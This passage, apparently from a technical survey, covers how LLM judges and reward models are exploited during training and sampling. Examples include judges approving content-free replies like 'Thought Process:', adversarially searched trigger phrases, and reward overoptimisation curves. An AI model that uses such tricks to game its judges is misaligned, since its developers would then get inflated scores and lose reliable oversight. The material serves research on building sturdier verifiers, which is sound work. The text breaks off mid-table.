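Text doesn't allow such tiny changes, so attackers search for words or phrases instead. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Raina and others in which adding the same short phrase to poor responses made judges much more likely to prefer them. Attackers often use the network's internal workings to guide their search, while a language model in training needs only the scores and can move as far from ordinary text as the training setup allows. Resistance to one kind of search therefore doesn't ensure resistance to the other. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model that withstood attacks based on its gradients but that a language model still learned to exploit.

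### Judges that approve a colon

Zhao and colleagues first noticed their judge's weakness when a training run went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions with reference answers. The judge, a much larger model called Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the reference and answered yes or no. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a small penalty on it. When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, its whole response was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases and "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3%. The judge approved about 90% of these responses.

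The researchers went on to test other judges with ten fixed responses:

- a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon;
- "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution";
- the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution".

They had the judges grade each of the ten responses on about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks, two covering general subjects and three covering maths. None of the responses contains an answer, so every approval is a false positive. The table gives each judge's average false positive rate, its highest rate for any one response on any one benchmark, and its accuracy on VerifyBench, a standard test of how well judges compare ordinary responses with reference answers.

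| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
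| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to these failures. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on VerifyBench, but Qwen's average false positive rate is more than four times as high. A judge with a low average rate on one benchmark can also fail badly on another. Claude 4 Sonnet approved empty responses only 0.7% of the time on average on one of the general benchmarks, but it approved a blank space for 57.7% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems.

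Missing instructions do not explain the failures. The prompt for the general-purpose models told them to reject any solution that was unclear or incomplete.

The researchers suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own, ignoring the response. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a general benchmark, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is at best partial. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the overall false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

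Blocking the ten responses would not solve the problem, because judges also accept similar ones. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases close in meaning to those they had tried. GPT-4o accepted one of the phrases they found, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of the GSM8K questions.

Their remedy was to train judges on more examples of empty responses. They added 20,000 examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. Each new response was only the first sentence of a solution and was labeled "no". None of them matched the ten test responses. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples produced Master-RM-7B, whose false positive rate averages 0.1% and is 2.9% at its highest. It agrees with human graders on ordinary answers about as well as GPT-4o does.

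Most of that improvement probably did not come from the new examples. Multi-sub RM started from the same model and used only the original 160,000 examples, and its average was already down to 1.1%. The new examples mainly reduced the worst cases. Zhao and colleagues report no training run with Master-RM as the judge. It resists phrases that people chose in advance, but a model in training might still find others that fool it.

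### What later work finds on judges

All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Research from 2026 suggests that the weakness persists, although its severity depends on how the attacker searches. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers searched for short trigger texts among the words that a judge itself was likely to produce. They pushed false positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Those rates are an upper bound. More realistic triggers, added to a response, produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges built from Llama models and at most 23% on those built from Qwen and Gemma models.

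Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that the combined verdicts of nine leading models carry about as much information as two independent votes.

Some newer judges reason at length before they reach a verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares them with ordinary judges by training language models against each kind and grading the results with a stronger "gold-standard" judge. With an ordinary judge, the reward rose throughout training while the gold-standard judge's scores began to fall. Models trained against reasoning judges got higher scores from the gold-standard judge, but Gupta and Joshi report that these models' outputs had fooled it. The better judge may have led the models to exploit errors that even a stronger judge makes, and those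 errors are harder for a developer to notice.

### Accuracy on outputs that keep changing

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs, but training changes the outputs that the judge will see. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the shift as an "exponential tilting" of the original distribution. When training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible result is

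π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose all outputs are equally good, but the reward model overrates one kind by 0.5, and β is 0.1. Each output of that kind becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as probable relative to the rest. If that kind made up 0.1% of the original outputs, it now makes up about 13%, or about 96% if the model overrates it by 1. A test on 1,000 of the original outputs would contain roughly one example of the error, so the error would barely affect the result.

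*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting model's outputs gives an inconsistent estimate for the later model's outputs, meaning that the estimate may not approach the right answer no matter how much more of the same data is collected.

Public benchmarks are even further from the outputs a reward model or judge will score during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares reward models' accuracy with how much language models improved when trained against them. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a popular benchmark, correlated negatively with the improvement, while accuracy on prompts close to those used in training predicted it much better. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests most of its judges on 1,000 responses from the model to be trained, half of them correct. But even this sample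 only represents the model before training, and the model's outputs change as it trains.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's accuracy can depend on which model's answers it reads. They had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak model, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Judges became slightly better at recognising right answers as the models writing them got stronger, so almost all of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong answers.

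This seems to be because weak and strong models make different kinds of mistakes. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can spot without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its wrong solution looks much like a right one. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once.

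These were different models, not successive versions of one model in training, and none had been trained to score well with the judge. So the result shows that a judge can get worse without being exploited. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that the result extends to judges given a reference answer, though they also cite a step-by-step reward model that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on.

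### Reward models are under-specified too

Eisenstein and colleagues argue that reward models are also underspecified, because the preference data don't determine how a model should score kinds of output missing from the data. Their argument is a good reason to doubt the division used so far, which attributes a test suite's errors to missing checks and a learned verifier's errors to bad judgement.

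They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and selects the training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same reward data, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size, across three tasks and three sizes. On ordinary held-out data, the accuracies of the 25 models typically varied by about a percentage point or less.

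Reward models from different pretraining runs diverged once the researchers optimised against them. When two of these models each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. Each model also scored the outputs it picked much higher than models from other pretraining runs did. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement. So a large part of an optimised output's score can depend on a random seed rather than on quality.

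If reward models err in different ways, combining them should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models, combining their scores by taking, for instance, the mean or median. They used a larger reward model to compare the best-of-n summaries with those of the original language model. The best-of-n summaries scored higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose them, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five pretraining runs. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later work that seeks similar benefits with less computation, such as by averaging the weights of several models.

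The ensembles did not eliminate overoptimisation. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data found more of it than the larger reward model did, presumably because the latter shared some errors with the models under test. Some faults appeared even when all five members came from different pretraining runs:

- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. Annotators had slightly preferred both traits, but the optimised summaries went far beyond anything in the data.
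- About half of the assistant's answers came to include lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data did, and the share was the same for preferred and rejected answers.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which makes a factual error less likely but also makes the summary less useful.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models in an ensemble extrapolate in the same wrong way. The ensemble then misses the error, because it can only signal uncertainty where its members disagree.

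These findings suggest that a reward model resembles a program that has passed a test suite. The preference pairs are a finite list of checks, many scoring rules satisfy them about equally well, and training returns one of those rules. The model may then score an unusual output wrongly because no annotator made the relevant comparison. In that sense, under-specification in the data causes adversarial error in the verifier, and the two are not separate kinds of failure.

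The two errors still differ in how the verifier scores outputs that its data don't cover. A suite of sorting tests gives every passing program the same score, so optimising against it doesn't favour incorrect programs over correct ones. A reward model may score some unfamiliar outputs above every good answer, and optimisation then pushes towards those outputs.

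## What happens when the best of many samples is chosen

Repeated samples from a fixed model all come from the same distribution, so any change in the share of wrong answers must come from how the verifier selects among them. This makes sampling an easy way to check whether a test suite's errors are passive. On a single task they are passive, because the share of accepted outputs that are wrong stays the same however many samples the developer draws. Over a mixture of easy and hard tasks, that share can rise with more samples, and if the verifier gives a graded score, the selected output can get steadily worse.

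### A ceiling for pass-or-fail verifiers

Suppose a model's output for some task is right with probability p. The verifier accepts right outputs at a rate t (the true positive rate) and wrong outputs at a rate f (the false positive rate). A single draw is both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The precision is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

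The number of samples, n, doesn't appear in this formula, because each draw is independent of the earlier ones.

Suppose each sample has a 20% chance of being correct (p = 0.2), and the verifier accepts every correct sample (t = 1) and 5% of incorrect ones (f = 0.05). The precision is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.04), so about 83% of accepted samples are correct. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is accepted, but doesn't change the precision. Going from one sample to ten raises the chance of getting an accepted output from 24% to 94%, and the chance of getting a correct one from 20% to 78%. With further sampling, the chance of a correct output approaches 83%, and the developer gets a false positive the other 17% of the time.

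The same result is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted output is right are

p/(1 − p) × t/f.

In the example, the odds are 1/4 × 20, or 5 to 1. Reducing f tenfold would raise the odds to 50 to 1 and the ceiling to 98%. Reducing t to 0.5 would lower the ceiling to 71%. Stroebl and colleagues note that false negatives matter less when a verifier never accepts wrong outputs, because the developer can draw more samples. When the verifier accepts some wrong outputs, false negatives also lower the ceiling.

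The ceiling also depends on the model. If the model never produces a correct output, every accepted output is wrong. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses sampling in terms of both the verifier's error rates and the model's "coverage", roughly how readily it produces good outputs.

All of this assumes that t and f don't depend on n, but they may if the verifier can compare candidates. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) had a language model generate many responses and then check them itself, and found that the model's checking became more accurate as the number of responses grew. Comparing responses directly was one of two techniques that helped. A test suite that runs each program separately doesn't become more accurate as the number of programs grows.

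### Why the share of wrong answers can still rise

Suppose the task set also includes an equal number of hard tasks, on which only 1% of the model's outputs are right. The verifier still accepts every right output and 5% of wrong ones. An output on a hard task passes with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%, and only 17% of the outputs that pass are right.

With one sample per task, most accepted answers come from easy tasks, because they produce a passing output four times as often as hard tasks. As n grows, nearly every hard task eventually gets an accepted answer, and most of those answers are wrong. The table gives expected results for 100 easy and 100 hard tasks.

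| Samples per task | Accepted answers | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| 10 | 139 | 86 | 54 | 61% |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Precision falls from 70% to 50% even though the verifier and the model have not changed. Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that the model had learned to exploit the tests.

The number of right answers never falls as samples are added, so whether to keep sampling depends on how much harm the wrong ones do. Going from 10 samples to 100 adds about 14 right answers and 46 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best choice in this example is 7 samples per task. If it does four times as much harm, the developer is better off not using the model at all.

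### Weak models and short test suites

Stroebl and colleagues measured these effects on HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and its extended tests as the truth. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. The extended tests include all the original ones, so the verifier had false positives but no false negatives.

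Models that wrote correct programs less often also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. The relationship was nearly linear across GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 models and Cohere's Command models. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models write more fragile code because they understand the tasks less well. They may be right, but the precision formula predicts a relationship in the same direction without that assumption, because a model with a lower p has a lower ceiling even if the tests reject its wrong programs just as often.

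Either way, the ceiling limits how far sampling can make up for a weak model. If 83% of a weak model's passing programs are right and a stronger model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't catch up no matter how many samples are drawn. Several models in the experiment couldn't catch up with GPT-4o for this reason. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. A task with no passing program scored 0. They took 200 samples for each HumanEval task, shuffled their order 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every limit on the number of attempts. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the models they plotted, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At high enough penalties,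 the best limit was zero. These figures exclude the price of computation, which would favour even fewer attempts.

The share of false positives rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues explain that, as in the example with easy and hard tasks, most HumanEval tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model. The model solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so later passes came mainly from the hard ones. The share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

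Stroebl and colleagues also read ten of the false positives. One program was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, and the original tests included no decimals. Another failed on an empty list, and a third used a loop that was too slow for large inputs. These look like ordinary mistakes. The researchers write that weaker models produce solutions that "exploit" the limits of the tests, but the models got no feedback from the tests during sampling. They could have written code to suit the tests only if they had seen the benchmarks in training, which the researchers did not investigate. False positives also followed instructions about things like naming conventions less well than correct programs did.

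The measured ceilings may be somewhat too low. Stroebl and colleagues counted every program that failed the extended tests as wrong, but Zhang's later audit confirmed real errors in only about half of such programs on MBPP. Stroebl and colleagues themselves mention that some tasks don't specify how to handle unusual inputs, so a program can fail for making a defensible choice. On the other hand, some programs that passed the extended tests may have had bugs those tests also missed.

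Stroebl and colleagues distinguish their work from that of Gao and colleagues on reward models. They argue that the limit on accuracy in their own setting comes directly from false positives "rather than reward misalignment". In both settings, a verifier credits bad outputs, but a reward model can also rank them first.

### When errors get the highest scores

Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are right and a reward model scores them all above nearly all the wrong ones. The exception is 0.1% of outputs, which are wrong but score higher than everything else. Best-of-n returns one of these errors whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability

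1 − 0.999ⁿ.

A pass-or-fail verifier with the same flaw accepts the right outputs and the same errors, which make up 0.1% of outputs, but it doesn't rank the outputs it accepts. An accepted output is therefore one of these errors with probability 0.001/0.201, or about 0.5%, for every n.

| Samples | Best-of-n returns a top-scoring error | Best-of-n returns a right output | Pass-or-fail sampling returns a right output |
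|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 1% | 88% | 89% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 99.5% |

Best-of-n is most accurate at 24 samples, where it returns a correct output about 97% of the time. Beyond that, extra samples are more likely to introduce a high-scoring error than to supply the first correct output. The model has not adapted to the verifier. It always had a small chance of producing these errors, and a larger sample is more likely to include one.

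The developer could avoid the decline by setting a threshold just below the scores of the right outputs and choosing at random among the outputs above it. This helps because the ranking above the threshold is harmful in this case. But if the highest scores belonged only to right outputs and the errors scored just above the threshold, discarding the ranking would make the result worse.

### One curve for both kinds of verifier

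Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to describe both pass-or-fail and graded verifiers. For one task, the curve plots T, the share of right outputs that the verifier accepts, against F, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, as the threshold for acceptance falls. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the verifier accepts nothing, to (1, 1), where it accepts everything.

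At any threshold, the odds that an accepted output is right are p/(1 − p) × T/F, as before. A larger n works like a higher threshold, because the best of many outputs has a very high score. For large n, the relevant value of T/F is therefore its value when T and F are both close to zero, which is the slope of the curve at its starting point.

Dorner and colleagues prove this for outputs that are either right or wrong. Let T′(0) be the slope at F = 0. If T(0) = 0 and the curve is smooth near that point, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches

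T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p)

as n grows. If T(0) is greater than 0, some right outputs score higher than every wrong one, and the accuracy approaches 100%. Sampling until an output exceeds a threshold has the same limit as the threshold rises.

A pass-or-fail verifier has only one point between the two corners, at F = f and T = t. The theorem requires a smooth curve, but joining (0, 0) to that point with a straight line gives the right answer. The line represents a verifier that accepts some of the passing outputs at random, much as best-of-n breaks ties at random. Its slope is t/f, which the formula turns into the precision ceiling again. The table applies this to the examples so far, all with p = 0.2.

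| Verifier | Slope at the start | Accuracy for very large n |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail, t = 1 and f = 0.05 | 20 | 83% |
| Pass-or-fail, accepting the 0.1% of outputs that are errors | 800 | 99.5% |
| Graded, with the same errors scored highest | 0 | 0% |
| Graded, with some right outputs above every wrong one | vertical | 100% |

The last two rows both show graded verifiers, so a graded score can be either the worst choice or the best one, depending on which samples the verifier scores highest.

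Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n accuracy never falls as n grows if the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. For accuracy to fall, the curve must get steeper somewhere, which means that outputs in some range of high scores are right less often than outputs in a lower range. A pass-or-fail verifier has a concave curve whenever it accepts right outputs at a higher rate than wrong ones, so drawing more samples on a single task can't lower accuracy.

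This result makes precise the idea that a test suite's errors are passive under sampling. It also shows that the relevant property of a verifier is how it ranks outputs, whatever kind of program it is. Tests that award points for speed could create a similar problem if the fastest passing programs got their speed by skipping necessary work.

### Small samples do not predict large ones

A verifier can do well on ordinary measures of quality even when some wrong outputs rank at the top. One such measure, the area under the ROC curve (A), is the chance that a random right output scores higher than a random wrong one. In the example with top-scoring errors, those errors make up one in 800 wrong outputs, so A is 99.875%. A developer would probably call that excellent, yet best-of-1,000 usually returns a wrong output.

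A trial with a few samples wouldn't reveal the problem either. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy by

p(1 − p)(2A − 1),

which in this case is 99.75% of the gain from a perfect verifier. Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a verifier's accuracy has a limit below 100%, then for any n there are two other verifiers that perform almost identically to it up to n samples, one of which eventually reaches 100% accuracy and the other 0%. If the original curve is concave, the better of the two can have a concave curve as well, so even a guarantee against decline wouldn't tell the developer how much further accuracy could rise.

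They found milder cases in experiments where language models scored maths answers from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a scale of 0 to 10. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost the same results up to best-of-3 and then diverged. Across the full GSM8K test set, judges built from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed alike with few samples but diverged with more. For individual questions, the researchers estimated each verifier's curve from 1,000 scored responses and used it to predict accuracy. The predictions closely matched the results.

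When the curve is concave, drawing outputs until one scores above a threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. The advantage disappears at large n. Best-of-n is easier to run, since the developer knows in advance how many outputs to generate and can generate them all at once.

Dorner and colleagues also show that in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and a KL penalty, the optimal model approaches the original distribution restricted to accepted outputs as the penalty shrinks towards zero. Its accuracy then equals the verifier's precision, as in sampling. With no penalty, though, every model whose outputs all pass earns the maximum reward, including one that produces only false positives. The ceiling for sampling therefore doesn't necessarily apply to training.

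### Measuring the rise and fall of the true reward

The curves so far assume that each output is right or wrong. Gao and colleagues studied graded quality, and in 2022 they made the first careful measurement of overoptimisation against reward models. Researchers had often seen the effect, but measuring it with people would have taken a very large number of judgements.

To avoid that cost, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated the score from this "gold" model as the true reward. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of responses to instructions, and the gold model labelled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers kept 10% of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses against each proxy,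 by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and R is the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gains. The two coefficients also relate to different forms of Goodhart's law. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

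Each formula implies a best amount of optimisation. For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times that distance. The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the distance and about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

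With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The gain drops to about 0.66 at 60,000 samples and reaches zero at about 24 million. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so the gain falls slowly as n increases. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

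The researchers chose the best-of-n formula by trying different forms on data with n up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, although the formula has no theoretical derivation.

Several other results bear on how far a developer can push a reward model:

- Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size, so results from small proxies could predict the peaks of larger ones.
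- More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance at any size.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, since it started from a higher score. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same size.
- A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on other training settings.

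The third result is surprising, because one might expect a more capable model to find a reward model's errors sooner. The comparison covered only two model sizes, both with the same kind of pretraining.

Although reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score. The increase in proxy score may therefore be a better way to compare methods than KL divergence.

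The main weakness of the design is the gold model. It is a learned reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so an error they share would count as a real improvement. The curves may therefore understate the problem, as the larger reward model used by Eisenstein and colleagues apparently did. Learning from the gold model was also easier than learning from people, because its labels always followed its own scores, whereas people label inconsistently. The proxies were not retrained on the new outputs during optimisation.

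### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let K be the allowed KL divergence and M the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They find that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

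√min(K, log M).

With few samples, K is smaller than log M and the gain follows √K, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling on the gain, because the data contain too little information to identify better outputs.

The theory treats choosing a response as picking from a set of random numbers. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction q of all possible responses relevant, and the comparisons cover at most 2M responses. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

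σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2qM))).

The part with K follows from a general limit on how much a distribution can shift towards high rewards within a given KL divergence. The part with M comes from counting responses. If no comparison includes a response, the best estimate of its reward is the average. So a developer can at best find the highest reward among the roughly 2qM relevant responses in the data. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the formula. Noise in the labels doesn't change the upper limit, and Aouad and colleagues construct cases that come within a constant factor of it.

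They advise letting K grow in line with log(qM). For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the number of samples should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. A developer with ten times as much data could use about ten times as many samples, but the extra samples would add little because the gain depends on the square root of a logarithm.

They tested the dependence on M in a larger version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score.

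For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, compared with 57.1% for a curve based on M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and the difference between the √log M and log M curves was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better for this proxy. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better when the labels were free of noise. The experiments therefore strongly support the finding that returns to data diminish quickly, but give weaker support to the exact formula. Over the range tested, √log M increases by only about 40% while the amount of data increases 500-fold.

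The formula limits the peak but doesn't describe what happens after it. It is consistent with a true reward that levels off once K passes log M, and with one that collapses. The experiments also recorded only the best n for each proxy, so the fits contain no information about the decline. The theory assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the data, whereas a trained network extrapolates to them, sometimes very badly. Describing the decline still requires the formula of Gao and colleagues. Aouad and colleagues note that the decline also appears in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

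### A direct comparison and its limits

None of this work compares a test suite with a learned verifier on the same candidates, though *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) seems to. Its main graph has one line for a verifier that runs programs and another for a learned verifier that only reads them.

The programs are sequences built from six simple operations on whole numbers, such as adding 1, doubling or squaring. For each of 60 tasks, the researchers chose a hidden program of four operations and recorded its results on eight inputs. A candidate's true reward is the fraction of those eight results that it matches. The learned verifier is a linear regression fitted to 1,000 scored programs per task. It scores a program based on its length and how often each operation and each pair of operations occurs.

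With one sample, both verifiers select programs with an average true reward of 0.079. With 2,048 samples, the execution verifier's choices average 0.831. The learned verifier's choices improve until about 512 samples and then get worse, falling to 0.104, even though the scores it gives them keep rising. These results seem to show clearly that running code is safe, unlike relying on learned judgement.

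But the execution verifier calculates the true reward itself, so it picks the best available program at every n and its line couldn't have fallen. A program that matches all eight results and fails on a ninth input would count as perfect, so the experiment can't detect the error that test suites are prone to. The learned verifier is also much simpler than a reward model or LLM judge. It captures how often each operation occurs but little about their order, even though order usually changes what a program computes.

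The collapse did not recur in a larger experiment with ten operations, about 10 billion possible programs and 120 tasks. Reddy M and Karmakar fixed their criteria for it in advance. The simple learned verifier's choices peaked at 0.191 with 256 samples and were at 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. A stronger learned verifier, which used 359 features of each program, kept improving up to 4,096 samples and reached 0.357. Both verifiers obtained a smaller share of the best available reward as the number of samples grew. At 4,096 samples, the simple verifier obtained 32% and the stronger one 59%.

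Best-of-n can lose efficiency even when the verifier has no exploitable errors. Reddy M and Karmakar show that if the proxy and true rewards follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, best-of-n achieves ρ times the gain of a perfect verifier for every n. The true reward then rises more slowly but never falls. The simple verifier, whose correlation was about 0.5, did worse than this model predicts, presumably because its errors had a pattern that selection could pick out.

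They also tested LLM judges on real code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to MBPP and HumanEval problems, and two judges scored the solutions without running them. On MBPP, the weaker judge, also Claude Haiku 4.5, obtained 84% of the best available reward with two samples and 73% with 32. The stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went from 86% to 82%, not a significant drop. On HumanEval, the weaker judge fell from 89% to 75%, but only 18 problems remained after the researchers excluded those on which every solution scored the same.

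In these experiments, the true reward is the result of running each benchmark's own unit tests. If those tests miss a bug, the program counts as correct, and a judge that spots the bug and lowers the program's score is penalized. The comparison therefore hides the unit tests' errors and may count some of them as the judge's.

Reddy M and Karmakar asked a model to write code that looked right but was subtly wrong, and most of the code was correct. They then searched ordinary sets of 32 solutions for the one that the judge overrated most. On average, the judge's score for that solution exceeded its true score by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. So ordinary sampling produces outputs that a judge badly overrates, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. But the researchers used the true scores to find these outputs, and a developer who keeps the solution the judge scores highest would often choose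 a different one.

A fairer comparison would use a short test suite and an LLM judge to choose from the same programs, then grade both sets of choices with a much stricter suite. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) does part of this, using the public tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, as one verifier and treating the public and private tests together as the truth. Adding an LLM judge to that set-up, with n in the thousands, would show whether the judge's choices get worse on problems where the short suite's precision stays level.

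## What happens when a model is trained against each verifier

When a developer samples from a fixed model, a verifier's errors affect only which outputs the developer keeps. In training, these errors also affect what the model produces next. How far the errors spread depends largely on whether the same trick works on many tasks.

### Training on a single task

In the simplest case, a developer trains a model on one task, with a reward of 0 or 1 and a penalty of β times the KL divergence. The best possible result is the exponential tilting described earlier, which weights an output with reward r by exp(r/β). All accepted outputs have the same reward, so their probabilities rise by the same factor.

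In the sampling example, 20% of outputs are right, 4% are false positives and the verifier rejects the other 76%. If β is 0.5, training makes each accepted output more likely relative to each rejected one by a factor of e², about 7.4. After training, 58% of outputs are right, 12% are false positives and 30% are rejects. False positives and right answers both become about three times as common, so the odds that an accepted output is right are still 5 to 1. A graded verifier that scored the false positives higher than the right answers would have lowered those odds.

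Real training moves in small steps and may not reach this optimum. Suppose the model has only three possible outputs (one right, one false positive and one that the verifier rejects), each with its own logit. Without a KL penalty, gradient ascent changes each logit at a rate equal to the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The two accepted outputs have the same reward, so the logit of the more likely one rises faster. If the right answer starts out five times as likely as the false positive, that ratio grows, and the false positive gains on the right answer only if it starts out more likely.

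### Training on many tasks at once

A language model uses the same weights for every task instead of having a separate logit for every possible answer. An update that makes a kind of output more likely on one task therefore usually makes it more likely on others.

Suppose the model can either attempt each task honestly, which gives a right answer 20% of the time, or use a trick that the verifier accepts on every task. At first, it uses the trick in 1% of its outputs. The verifier makes no other errors. The table shows the best possible result for β = 0.1, depending on what training can adjust.

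| What training can adjust | Outputs that use the trick | Right answers |
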